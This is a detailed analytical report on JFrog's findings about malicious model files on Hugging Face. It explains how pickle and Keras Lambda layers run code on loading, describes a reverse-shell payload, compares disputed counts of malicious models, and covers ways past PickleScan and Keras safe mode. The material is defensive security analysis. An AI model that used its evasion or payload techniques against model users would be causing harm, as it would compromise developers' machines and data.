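# JFrog's research on malicious models on Hugging Face and its supply-chain warnings

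## What did JFrog find on Hugging Face in February 2024?

Hugging Face is the largest public model hub, a site where anyone can upload or download trained AI models. The company started in 2016 as a chatbot business, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast, with users creating new AI repositories*, and later became a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025.

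People download models because training one from scratch is expensive. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model does its job. Anyone who has the file of weights can skip the training. A data scientist can download it, load it with a line or two of Python, and have a working text classifier or image generator. The file often comes from a stranger, and the machine that opens it often holds company data and access keys.

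JFrog is a Nasdaq-listed software company that sells tools for storing and screening the software supply chain, meaning all the outside code, packages and files that an organisation builds into its own products. Its Artifactory tool stores an organisation's copies of these packages, and its Xray tool checks them for security problems. JFrog (2026) reported about 6,600 customer organisations and revenue of $531.8 million for 2025, 7% of it from core security products.

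In late February 2024 JFrog published *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a blog post by David Cohen, one of its senior security researchers. The news had reached the press by 28 February, when Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024) appeared. JFrog reported finding around 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that carried real, harmful payloads (hidden code that runs on the victim's machine), and it analyzed one of them in detail. The post ends by recommending Artifactory, a JFrog product, as a way to block such models, so the company had a commercial interest. It also includes the payload JFrog extracted, which lets readers check the central technical claim.

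### How opening a model file can run code

A program holds a model in memory as connected Python objects. To save the model, the program converts these objects into a sequence of bytes. Loading the model converts the bytes back into objects, which is called deserialization. Python's built-in tool for both steps is pickle. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, uses pickle when torch.save writes a model file and torch.load reads it.

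JSON, a common text format, holds only data and by default can represent little besides numbers, text and lists. Pickle can save a far wider range of Python objects because it stores instructions for rebuilding them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a stack of instructions that Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Some of these instructions import a function or class by name. Another, REDUCE, calls the imported function or class with arguments that also come from the file.

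Harmless files need this too, because rebuilding a complicated object often means calling a function that constructs it. The author of a Python class can choose that function by writing a method named \_\_reduce\_\_. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the method should preferably return a group of two to six items, starting with something Python can call and the arguments to call it with. Pickle writes both into the file. When the file is loaded, Python makes the call and treats the result as the restored object. By default, it does not check whether the function has anything to do with restoring objects.

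An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

1. The attacker writes a class whose \_\_reduce\_\_ method names a function that executes commands, with the attacker's own code as the argument.
2. The attacker saves an object of that class inside a model file and uploads the file to a hub.
3. A user downloads the file and calls torch.load.
4. Python follows the instructions in the file, imports the named function and calls it. The payload runs before the user has asked the model to do anything.

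Pickle stores functions by name only, so an attacker cannot put a newly written function into the file. Hugging Face's engineers show that this gives little protection, because the file can name exec, a built-in Python function that runs any text as code, and supply a whole program as the text. In their demonstration, the doctored file prints a taunt and then delivers the data the recipient expected. A model file can work the same way: the payload runs first, and then a usable model loads.

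This weakness was known before JFrog's research. Python's developers tell users never to unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source. *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a joint post by the research group EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI company Stability AI, described the weakness as widely known in computer security but "not common knowledge in the broader ML community".

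PyTorch's standard loading tool, torch.load, did not protect users by default either: when JFrog published its post, the tool used pickle without restrictions unless the user asked for something safer. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice on PyTorch's developer forum, mikaylagawarecki called that default "inherently unsafe" and cited an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who attacked a large training cluster in part by inserting such exploits into saved models. PyTorch (2025) changed the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, eleven months after JFrog's post. Since then torch.load has accepted only arrays of numbers, simple data types, dictionaries and any types the user has expressly allowed, so a payload of the kind JFrog described should now produce an error instead of running. Users can still switch the restriction off, and PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation page still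 includes the instruction never to load data from an untrusted source.

### Hugging Face's safeguards in early 2024

Hugging Face knew about the problem and had taken several steps to address it. It ran every uploaded file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that the company says does not cover pickle exploits. A second scan checked for those by reading the instructions in each pickle file without executing them. It listed everything the file would import and highlighted suspicious entries on the file's web page. Hugging Face says it built an internal tool for this and then worked with the makers of PickleScan, an open-source scanner that does the same job.

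JFrog noted that Hugging Face's scan marked suspect models as "unsafe" but left them available for download at the user's own risk. Hugging Face did not block them because ordinary PyTorch files also contain import instructions, and a list of imports cannot show what the code is for. Hugging Face described its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best-effort and "not 100% foolproof", and told users that they were responsible for checking files. In the joint post with EleutherAI, the partners wrote that the best they could do for existing PyTorch files was to flag the suspicious-looking ones. Such a label helps people who look at the model's web page, but it does much less for someone whose script downloads the model by name without displaying the page.

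Hugging Face's more thorough response was safetensors, a file format that stores only a model's numbers and has no place for code that would run on loading. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the format's library, and *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, May 2023) reports the results. According to the joint post, the firm found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code, but did find missing checks that allowed one file to pass as two different formats, which the developers then fixed. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many people use to load language models, already preferred safetensors files when the user had the format's library installed.

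However, a safe format protects people only when they use it, and on an open hub the uploader picks the format. Someone who wants to distribute a payload will upload a pickle file. JFrog pointed out that models made with Keras, another library, can also carry code. Safetensors has since spread widely, and in 2026 it joined the PyTorch Foundation, as the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* records. But pickle is still in use. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described people who download models from public sources as having "little to no protection" against malicious files.

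### The baller423 model and its copies

JFrog had built its own system that scanned every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. It flagged a PyTorch model named goober2, which a new user called baller423 had uploaded. Both the model and the account had disappeared by the time JFrog published. JFrog's researchers opened the file with fickling, a Trail of Bits tool for analysing pickle files, and extracted the payload, which the uploader had apparently inserted through the \_\_reduce\_\_ method.

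The payload was a reverse shell, which makes the victim's machine connect to another computer and run the commands it receives. Firewalls commonly block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones, so a reverse shell can often get past them. Whoever controls the other computer can do anything the user who loaded the model could do, such as read files, copy access keys or install more programs.

The code first checked which operating system it was running on. On Linux and macOS, it opened the connection in the background and attached the system's command shell to it while the model went on loading. On Windows, it kept trying to connect until it succeeded, then started PowerShell, the Windows command program, and relayed text in both directions. JFrog called the backdoor silent, which is accurate for Linux and macOS. But on Windows the code waited for PowerShell to close before it let the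 loading continue, so a user would probably have seen the program hang.

The code contacted an address belonging to KREONET, a high-speed network for universities and research institutes in South Korea. Shortly after goober2 disappeared, JFrog found more models with the same payload and different addresses. One of them, baller13, came from an account named star23 and was still online when the post appeared. Its code was identical except for the address, which belonged to a machine in a data centre. JFrog thought the similar names might mean the two accounts were connected. The matching code makes that seem a fair guess, although anyone who had downloaded goober2 could have copied it. The uploader had written on baller13's page that people should not download the model.

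Users reported on the page of another star23 model, baller8, that it contained a dangerous payload. After several such reports, Hugging Face blocked the model, a stronger measure than a warning label. JFrog concluded from the reports that these users were victims. They may have been, but they could also have noticed a warning label or scanned the file, and complained without ever loading it. JFrog named no victim and described no damage to anyone's machine.

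To learn what the people behind the models wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy machine that looks worth attacking and records what intruders do to it. The researchers put it on an external server, isolated from any sensitive network, and stocked it with fake secrets and applications a data scientist would use. The decoy connected to the server run by the people behind the models, but no commands arrived, and the connection ended abruptly after a day.

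The connection showed that a machine at the other end was accepting connections, so the address in the payload was more than a placeholder. The silence that followed is hard to interpret. The operator may have forgotten about the experiment, wanted only a sign that the code had run, or been a criminal who recognised the decoy. JFrog did not specify which of the addresses it had reached.

### Who was behind it

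JFrog thought the uploaders might well be researchers or AI practitioners, and most of the evidence supports this. The strongest evidence is the warning against downloading, since a thief who depends on people opening a file has little reason to tell them not to. The model names also support it, because an attacker looking for victims would more likely imitate a popular model than name one goober2. The KREONET address is weaker evidence. It shows where the receiving computer was, but an intruder who had taken over a university machine would have left the same trace. JFrog reported no academic link for baller13, whose code connected to a machine in a data centre.

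Still, these uploads differed from the usual researcher's demonstration. JFrog wrote that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face came from researchers or bug-bounty hunters (people whom companies pay to report flaws) trying to get code to run for seemingly legitimate purposes. Their demonstrations typically do something visible and harmless, such as opening the calculator, which proves the flaw as well as a reverse shell does. JFrog said that security researchers should refrain from "publishing real working exploits or malicious code", and that the uploader broke this principle when the code tried to connect to a genuine address.

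The objection holds up even if the uploader meant no harm. Anyone who loaded goober2 on a connected machine gave a stranger the chance to control it, and whoever later took over the receiving address would have had the same chance. People who download the file by script don't see a notice on a web page. The case looks more like a reckless experiment than a criminal campaign, but confidence in that judgment is moderate at best because nobody has publicly identified the uploader.

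In its opening paragraphs, JFrog warned of "large-scale data breaches or even corporate espionage" and of consequences for entire organisations across the globe. That is a reasonable description of what a reverse shell on the right computer could lead to, but it goes well beyond the evidence from February 2024. JFrog observed a working payload, several copies of it, some user complaints and one connection over which no command arrived. It reported no theft and gave no download figures for goober2 or related models. The press repeated the stronger version. Vumetric's summary said that some of the models gave attackers a "persistent backdoor", but the code that JFrog printed installs nothing and does not restart itself. The connection would end with the program that had loaded the model, and would reopen only if someone loaded the file again.

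JFrog itself had uploaded test models to Hugging Face. Its post mentions m3e\_biased, which its research team uploaded under the account name MustEr to show that a payload could get past the platform's scan without a warning. The company drew its ethical line between simulated attacks like this one and code that calls a live server, but it does not always follow that distinction when it uses the word "malicious". *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, a documentation page for JFrog's Xray, gives gpt2-elite, another upload from the MustEr account, as its example of a malicious package that Xray has found.

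## How many of the models JFrog counted were dangerous?

Two claims in JFrog's 2024 post are hard to reconcile. JFrog wrote that its count of around 100 models included only those with "real, harmful payloads" and excluded false positives, harmless files that a scanner flags as dangerous. But it also attributed most of the "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face to researchers and bug-bounty hunters, and in a caption it described one that opened the calculator on a Mac as an "unharmful" demonstration.

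The company then told the technology news site Ars Technica that only ten of the models were "truly malicious". Both numbers can be right if the 100 covers every model whose hidden code runs on loading, and the ten covers those whose code would harm the person who loads it. A calculator demonstration belongs in the larger group because it runs a command, but few readers would call it a real, harmful payload. Anyone who relied on the post alone would have overestimated the number of harmful models by a factor of about ten.

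According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, about half of the 100 models could hijack objects on a user's device and about 20% opened a reverse shell. PyTorch models made up 95% of the total and Keras models the rest. Neither the article nor JFrog's post explains what hijacking an object involves, so it is hard to judge how dangerous that half was.

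Twenty percent of 100 models would be about 20 models with reverse shells, twice the number that JFrog called truly malicious. One would expect JFrog to count all of them as harmful. It may have excluded some because they pointed to a placeholder address where nothing would answer, or because it gave the uploaders the benefit of the doubt. The percentages could also describe payloads rather than models, since one model can hold several. JFrog's post doesn't list the models, so readers can't use it to verify the count of ten.

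### How the press repeated the number

Most press reports repeated the figure of 100 without the qualification. Vumetric opened with "at least 100", which turned an approximate count into a minimum. Computing wrote that approximately 100 models "harbour malicious code". Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) listed reverse shells as one threat among several. The Next Web (2026) put the figure at more than 100.

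The Batch repeated JFrog's caveat that other security researchers might have uploaded the models. It also traced "many other flagged models" to KREONET, although JFrog had linked only the goober2 payload to that network.

*Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro, differs further from JFrog's findings. Its table of real-world cases places the payloads in "model cards and metadata" and lists the impact as compromised developer environments. JFrog found the payloads in the model files themselves, and the only compromised machine it documented was a decoy it had set up.

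### An independent search

The best outside check comes from a team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a detection system the team ran for more than three months on Ant Group's copy of Hugging Face. MalHug covered 705,991 models, all the team could collect by July 2024 without special access.

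MalHug first lists a pickle file's instructions without running them and looks for any that import or call something. If it finds any, it uses fickling to turn the file back into readable Python and pulls out the suspicious code. For a Keras model, it looks for a Lambda layer, which can hold arbitrary Python code, and decompiles the contents.

MalHug then traces how data moves through the extracted code. For example, code looks like theft if it reads a computer's environment variables, which often contain access keys, and passes them to a function that sends web requests. MalHug also uses text patterns to catch what this tracing misses, such as shell commands written as plain text. Experienced researchers reviewed the findings by hand.

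Zhao and colleagues reported 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle-type formats and 15 with Keras Lambda layers. Their count is close to JFrog's 100, and they were not selling JFrog's products. But it doesn't show that 91 models were dangerous, because it includes proofs of concept, which are harmless demonstrations that code can be made to run. They list proof of concept as one of the main classes of behavior, alongside remote control and theft of sensitive information, but their text doesn't give the number of models in each class.

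The two counts also share some material. Zhao and colleagues attributed ten of their malicious models to star23, the account behind baller13. All ten opened reverse shells to addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and all carried a "for research use" label and a warning against downloading. Zhao and colleagues still considered them a serious risk because the code made real connections. Nothing published connects these ten models with the ten that JFrog called truly malicious, and JFrog's figure came several months earlier.

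The independent count may also include JFrog's own test models. The MalHug paper shows how the tool takes apart a pickle file using gpt2-elite, a model from MustEr, the account behind JFrog's test model m3e\_biased.

Some of the clearest criminal code that MalHug found was in scripts that run when a user loads certain datasets on Hugging Face. The system found nine malicious scripts of this kind, including one that stole saved passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server. Counts of malicious models, including JFrog's, leave these scripts out.

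The figure of 91 could also be too low. MalHug searches for functions on a list of known dangers, and its developers acknowledge that the list may be incomplete. They had no reference collection of malicious models to measure how many it missed. A deleted model, such as goober2, would be counted only if it had been copied before its owner removed it.

MalHug's results on false alarms are more conclusive. Hugging Face's scan labelled getattr, a built-in Python function that fetches a named part of an object, as unsafe. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in model files, checked what each call fetched, and found no abuse. They list only 78 uses of the other main suspicious functions in pickle files, such as exec and os.system. So getattr made up about 98% of the listed uses, but as far as the researchers could tell, none of the attacks used it.

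### JFrog's scanner of March 2025

JFrog built a new scanner to deal with this problem. JFrog (2025) announced in March that Hugging Face users would see its results next to those of the site's existing scanners. DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* described the scanner's selling point: it decompiles the code and follows the flow of data, broadly as MalHug had done.

The scanner first checks whether a model file contains code, as most scanners do. It then extracts the code, decompiles it, and rewrites the result in a standard form, so that it can compare the same operation across files regardless of how the author wrote it. Finally, it uses the context of each suspicious call to discard the harmless ones.

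JFrog demonstrated this on a test file that an unknown person had uploaded under the name THIS\_MODEL\_IS\_BENIGN\_ANY\_DETECTION\_IS\_AN\_FP.pkl. Hugging Face marked it as unsafe because it contained this call:

`getattr(Detect, 'forward')`

Detect is a component of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images, and forward is the standard name for the function that passes data through a model. The call fetches a piece of the model's own code. JFrog contrasted it with a dangerous use of the same function:

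`getattr(os, 'system')`

Here `os` is Python's module for working with the operating system, and `system` runs any command as if the user had typed it. The next line of JFrog's example uses it to delete the user's files. To distinguish these two calls, a scanner has to read the arguments as well as the name `getattr`.

According to JFrog, more than 96% of the models that Hugging Face marked as unsafe after a pickle scan were false positives, many of them flagged because of getattr. JFrog was selling a remedy for the problem, and the text of its post doesn't give the number of models behind the percentage. But MalHug's earlier results support this finding, and it is credible as a rough estimate of the share of these alarms that were false.

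JFrog also used the 96% figure for a different claim. At the top of the post, it wrote that its scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives". If Hugging Face's old scanner flags 1,000 models and 960 of them are harmless, 96% of its flags are false positives. A new scanner that removed 96% of those false positives would still leave about 38. The post's analysis supports the claim that 96% of the old scanner's flags were false positives, but JFrog presented no separate test of how many false positives its own scanner leaves.

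A scanner can also make the opposite error, a false negative, by marking a dangerous file as safe. JFrog reported 25 malicious models that other scanners had missed, and its post describes two cases. Hugging Face had marked the first, zpbrent/transfo-xl, as safe. When a user loaded it, it downloaded and loaded a second model from the same account, zpbrent/reuse, which held the payload. JFrog did not describe what the payload did.

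The other case was MustEr/vgg16\_light, a Keras model whose Lambda layer opened the Windows calculator. Hugging Face had marked it only as suspicious, a label that more than 28,000 models carried at the time, including a legitimate one with 3 million monthly downloads. JFrog called the model's label a dangerous false negative and saw "clear malicious intent" in the model. It conceded that the command seemed harmless, but pointed out that an attacker could easily replace it.

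A year earlier, JFrog had called a calculator payload harmless. The model also came from the MustEr account, so it was very likely a JFrog researcher's test of a scanner. The post does not mention the connection.

The example is a fair test of scanners, because a file that can open the calculator without permission can do worse, and a good scanner should report it. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, the page that introduces JFrog's tool to users, separates the two questions more carefully and notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. The problem is when a company presents its scanner's total detections as a count of attacks. If the 25 models that other scanners missed include test uploads like vgg16\_light, they show that those scanners had gaps, but not that 25 attackers got past them.

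JFrog's documentation leaves the ambiguity unresolved. JFrog writes there that a model can carry Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label without being malicious. It also says its own system is good at clearing false alarms caused by "high-quality research", but the same page presents MustEr's gpt2-elite as malicious.

### The counts from 2025 and 2026

JFrog next published a growth rate without a count of malicious models. In a press release on its site dated 1 April, JFrog (2025) said that people had added more than a million models to Hugging Face in 2024, "with an accompanying 5x increase in malicious models". KBI.Media's copy of the release, *JFrog Enables Trusted AI*, gives 6.5 times instead, as does SiliconANGLE (2025). Techzine specified that the 6.5-fold rise was from 2023 to 2024. One figure may be a correction of the other, but JFrog doesn't explain the difference in the release on its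 site.

Both figures are less alarming when compared with the growth of Hugging Face itself. JFrog later estimated that the number of new models each year roughly quadrupled over the same period. If malicious models rose fivefold, their share of new uploads rose by about a quarter, or by about 60% if they rose 6.5-fold. This increase might partly reflect more thorough scanning, since JFrog's system was still new in early 2024.

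Verma and Patel say JFrog found 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face. They don't explain what counted as malicious code or when JFrog made the count. The figure would fit between JFrog's count of 100 in early 2024 and its next total, but it deserves little weight because the only evidence for it is second-hand.

*2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), JFrog's annual report, puts the number of malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025 at 495. JFrog described them as "carrying live payloads", including reverse shells, credential harvesting and system command execution.

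The report's methodology section does not explain how JFrog chose the 495 models, so it is unclear how many could have hurt someone. The number appears in a chapter about packages "deliberately crafted to harm", which on a plain reading would exclude demonstrations. But a demonstration that opens a calculator also executes a system command, and a year earlier JFrog had treated executing system commands as a sign of malicious intent. If only a tenth of the models were truly malicious, as in 2024, there would be about 50, but this figure is only an illustration because JFrog has published no such split for 2025.

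eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026* (2026) paired the 495 figure with the claim that 53% of organizations pull models directly from public registries such as Hugging Face. In the underlying survey, 53% of respondents mainly ran AI models on their own systems, but only 19% mainly ran open-source models from places like Hugging Face. The rest of the 53% ran models they had trained themselves or bought. The confusion began with JFrog's summary, which describes the whole 53% as using Hugging Face and similar registries.

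Protect AI, another security company whose scanner runs on Hugging Face, has produced far larger totals than JFrog. The Next Web reported that Protect AI had scanned more than 4 million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. Hugging Face had only a little over 2 million public models in 2025, so the 4 million probably includes several versions of the same model.

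An issue is also a much broader category than a malicious model. It includes anything merely suspicious, so a legitimate model with a Lambda layer could be counted. The affected models average nearly seven issues each. Although 51,700 is more than 100 times JFrog's 495, it counts models that might merit a look, so it isn't evidence that JFrog missed 51,000 attacks.

### Why the rates do not form a trend

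MalHug's 91 malicious models among 705,991 come to about 1 in 7,750. JFrog's 495, divided by the 1.4 million models that it says people added to Hugging Face in 2025, come to about 1 in 2,800. The second rate is nearly three times the first, but this doesn't show that the danger nearly tripled in a year or so, mainly because the two rates have different denominators.

MalHug's rate covers everything in Ant Group's copy of the site in July 2024, including uploads from several earlier years, while JFrog's is based on a single year's new uploads. It isn't clear that all 495 models JFrog counted were uploaded that year, since a scanner running in 2025 could also have found older ones. MalHug's total also includes 133,058 empty repositories. Excluding them raises its rate to about 1 in 6,300 and narrows the gap with JFrog's.

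The definitions differ as well. The MalHug paper states that its count includes some proofs of concept, but JFrog doesn't state whether its own does. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) defines a malicious model as one that performs any dangerous operation, such as opening a network connection or running a command, which would seem to include opening the calculator. By contrast, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which tests models by running them, reports only four samples of real-world malware.

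With numbers this small, one person can also noticeably change the rate. The star23 account uploaded ten of MalHug's 91 models, or 11%, all with essentially the same payload but different addresses. A researcher who uploads 50 variants of a harmless test could raise a year's total by a tenth.

JFrog's own figures can't be compared from year to year either. The company published a count in 2024, a multiple in 2025 and another count in 2026. It described the 495 as Hugging Face's first appearance among the sources it tracks for malicious packages. The number of malicious uploads probably grew, if only because the site grew so fast. To show that the share of dangerous models grew, JFrog would have to apply one definition to every year, date each model by when it was uploaded and count the demonstrations separately. Its scans go back to at least early 2024, so it may already have most of the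 data.

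## What weaknesses has JFrog found in model formats and scanners?

JFrog's counts cover uploaded files, but much of its other research covers vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that would let a malicious file run code it shouldn't or get past a scanner. Attackers may never exploit a given vulnerability, and a malicious model may not need one. The pickle format, for example, allows files to run code, so there is no flaw to fix when a library runs code from a pickle file. The second part of JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) explains that such a library therefore gets no CVE, the public identifier of a known vulnerability.

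### When each format can run code

An attacker can use a model file to do harm when someone loads the model, or later, when it makes a prediction from new data. In March 2025, JFrog sorted the main formats by when they allow such attacks. The MalHug team had rated the same formats in 2024 by how open each was to code injection.

| Format | When an attack can happen, according to JFrog | Risk of code injection, according to Zhao and colleagues |
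|---|---|---|
| Pickle and its relatives, such as Joblib and Dill | On loading | Insecure |
| TensorFlow and Keras formats | On loading or at prediction | Potentially insecure |
| GGUF | At prediction | Secure |
| ONNX | At prediction, through altered results or leaked data | Secure |

Keras models are risky mainly because of Lambda layers. A layer is one step in a model's calculation, and Keras normally supplies the code for it. A Lambda layer instead runs custom code written by the model's author, which Keras can store in the file as compiled Python encoded as text. A scanner has to decode and decompile that text to determine what the code does. According to JFrog, existing scanners didn't do this, so they gave legitimate models the same "suspicious" label as the MustEr calculator model.

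TensorFlow's developers describe the SavedModel format as insecure for untrusted models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025).

The two ratings of ONNX are compatible because Zhao and colleagues considered only code injection when they rated it "secure". ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, limits a model to predefined operations, which leaves little room for arbitrary code. But an attacker can arrange those operations into what JFrog calls an architectural backdoor, a hidden part of the model's structure that changes its results.

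The disagreement over GGUF, a format widely used to run language models on one's own computer, is harder to resolve. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports no known dangerous operations in GGUF, and none of the three case studies in JFrog's post involves a GGUF file. Both sides could be right if the danger comes from flaws in a program that reads GGUF files rather than the format itself, but JFrog's post doesn't make that distinction.

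### Models that load other models

A scanner can examine a file correctly and still miss an attack if the payload is in a different file. For example, zpbrent/transfo-xl passed as safe because it fetched its payload from zpbrent/reuse. The file in transfo-xl used a function from Hugging Face's own transformers library to look up the standard command for downloading and loading something from the hub. Both are ordinary parts of the library, so a scanner that searches for dangerous names is unlikely to flag them.

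Loading a second file doesn't prove bad intent. Kellas and colleagues found two legitimate models, made with the MeloTTS library, that load another pickle file while making a prediction. As a second line of defence, JFrog suggests Curation, a product that blocks downloads of models identified as high-risk. Curation helps only if someone has already identified the second model as high-risk.

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) prints the payload in zpbrent/reuse. The payload creates a file named HACKED when someone loads the model, which makes it a proof of concept. The account name also points to a researcher. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) credits Peng Zhou with independently reporting a vulnerability and links to a GitHub account called zpbrent. Like the MustEr calculator model, zpbrent/reuse therefore looks like a researcher's test.

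### Flaws in services, client programs and "safe" formats

An attacker can also plant a malicious model somewhere people trust more than a stranger's Hugging Face page, such as a registry where an organisation keeps its own models. The first part of JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) reports 22 vulnerabilities in 15 machine-learning projects, and the ones most relevant to malicious models affect these registries.

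In Weave, a Weights & Biases tool for evaluating language-model applications, a user with few privileges could read any file on the server, including one that held access keys. If an administrator's key was among them, the user could take over the server and add malicious code to the stored models. Any colleague or automated system that loaded one of those models would then run the code. ZenML, which makes software for building machine-learning pipelines, had a flaw in its cloud service that let someone with read-only access become an administrator. Both companies fixed the flaws.

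Other flaws on JFrog's list did not involve a model file at all:

- Deep Lake, a database for AI, inserted the name of a dataset into a system command without checking it, so a specially written name could run further commands.
- Vanna.AI turns questions into database queries and draws charts of the results with Python code that a language model writes. JFrog's researchers worded a question so that the code did what they wanted.
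- Mage, a tool for data pipelines, could give a deleted user command access to the server until that person's login token expired, by default 30 days after its creation.

JFrog attributes these weaknesses to the immaturity of the field. It counted 15 critical CVEs in two years for MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, compared with two for Jenkins, a long-established tool for automating software builds. The explanation is plausible, but CVE counts also rise when more researchers look for vulnerabilities, as JFrog's own team was doing.

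The second part of the series, from December 2024, covers client programs, which data scientists run themselves. MLflow displayed error messages without removing web code from them. A malicious project file could put a script into one, and in JupyterLab, an environment for writing Python in a browser, the script could then run Python commands. H2O, another machine-learning platform, had a weakness much like pickle's. Importing a model rebuilt Java objects from the file without adequate checks, which could run an attacker's code.

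JFrog also gave two examples to show that a format can be dangerous even if it isn't designed to run code on loading. The first involved TorchScript, a form of PyTorch model that can run without Python. JFrog found that a TorchScript model could overwrite files anywhere on the computer once the user gave it some input, even with PyTorch's weights-only setting, which later became the default for torch.load. If the model overwrote a pickle file that another program later loaded, the attacker could run code. The second example was MLeap, a library for deploying models, which unpacked zipped models without checking where the files inside would end up.

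Both flaws are real, but neither is in safetensors. JFrog still told users never to load untrusted models, "even from Safetensors or other seemingly safe formats". The MLeap example is also weak because it concerns SavedModel, which JFrog itself listed three months later among the formats that can execute arbitrary code.

### Who found the Keras safe-mode flaw?

Keras introduced safe mode, which is on by default, to refuse any Lambda layer that contains embedded Python code. But a Keras file also has a text description of the model's structure, which can name functions already installed on the user's computer. Because of a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-1550, Keras looked up whatever function the description named and could run it during loading. Safe mode did not prevent this because the file itself contained no code.

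MITRE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), the official record, credits Gabriele Digregorio, a researcher at Politecnico di Milano, and does not mention JFrog. JFrog's post on safe mode, published on 12 March 2025, the day after the record appeared, describes a closely related attack through Lambda layers and then a way to bypass the fix. JFrog's discovery of the bypass, CVE-2025-8747, is better documented. JFrog's *Keras untrusted model arbitrary file write* (2025) credits it to the company's researcher Andrey Polkovnichenko. Digregorio and colleagues acknowledge that credit and say they reported the problem independently at about the same time.

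The workaround was possible because Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, limited model files to functions from Keras's own packages but still allowed some that an attacker could misuse. One of them downloads a file and saves it to a chosen folder, so a malicious model could put a file where it would give the attacker access to the computer. Digregorio and colleagues found that a model could also call a Keras function that switched safe mode off. Older Keras files were even easier to exploit, because Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting when it loaded them.

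When Digregorio's team reported the problem with older files, Google's security team declined to fix it, saying it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3. Digregorio's team also tested Hugging Face's scanners, which by then included JFrog's, and found that an attacker could distribute such exploits undetected.

In its 2026 report, JFrog reassessed 28 vulnerabilities that the US National Vulnerability Database had rated critical and agreed with that rating only for CVE-2025-1550. However, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the vulnerability as critical (9.8 out of 10) under version 3 of the standard scoring system but high (7.3) under version 4. Google assigned the lower score, which reflects that a user has to load the malicious file, as in most attacks through model hubs.

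### How files got past PickleScan

A scanner protects users only if it reads a file in the same way as the program that will load it. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three vulnerabilities in PickleScan, each with a severity score of 9.3. In two of them, PickleScan and PyTorch handled the same file differently:

- **CVE-2025-10155:** PickleScan used the extension in the file's name to decide how to read it, but PyTorch looks at the contents. A misleading extension could make the scan fail on a file that PyTorch would load.
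- **CVE-2025-10156:** PyTorch often saves models as zip archives, which contain checksums, numbers that reveal whether the data has been damaged. PickleScan stopped with an error if a checksum was wrong, while PyTorch ignored the mismatch and loaded the model.

The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-10157, arose because PickleScan matched names too narrowly. Its list of dangerous imports included certain modules (packages of Python code), but it did not flag some of the components inside them as equally dangerous. JFrog wrote that an attacker could bypass the check completely, but PickleScan still marked JFrog's test file as "Suspicious" instead of "Dangerous", so a user would have seen a weaker warning.

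JFrog reported all three flaws on 29 June 2025, and PickleScan's developer fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. JFrog published the details in December and did not report any attacks that had used the flaws. It advised organisations to remove models whose scans fail for any reason. Even before the fix, this rule would have caught files with a misleading extension or a bad checksum.

JFrog's post overstates the danger when it says that loading an untrusted PyTorch model means executing arbitrary code, because PyTorch had made the weights-only setting its default ten months earlier. A malicious file that PickleScan missed would still have had to get past that restriction, unless the user or another library had switched it off.

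### Blocklists or allowlists?

PickleScan relies mainly on a blocklist, a list of operations known to be dangerous, so it can miss a dangerous operation that nobody has listed yet. An allowlist instead rejects everything except approved operations.

JFrog defends the blocklist, as long as a dedicated research team keeps it up to date. It argues that a strict allowlist slows developers down, makes them miss deadlines and encourages them to switch the protection off. JFrog sells the kind of research that a good blocklist needs, but its claim about developers switching off protection has independent support. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-analysis library, turns off PyTorch's weights-only restriction because its own models cannot load with it.

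The team responded with PickleBall, which generates a separate allowlist for each library. An object-detection model, for example, needs the classes that describe it but doesn't need to run system commands. PickleBall analyses the library's source code, starting from the model's definition, to determine which other types of object the model can contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them. It then produces a list of what a file may import and a shorter list of the functions it may call.

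When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces these lists. If the model file imports something not on the lists, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A legitimate model can therefore load even if the analysis missed something the model never needs, such as a record of its training settings. Producing the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing them added a median of 1.75% to loading time.

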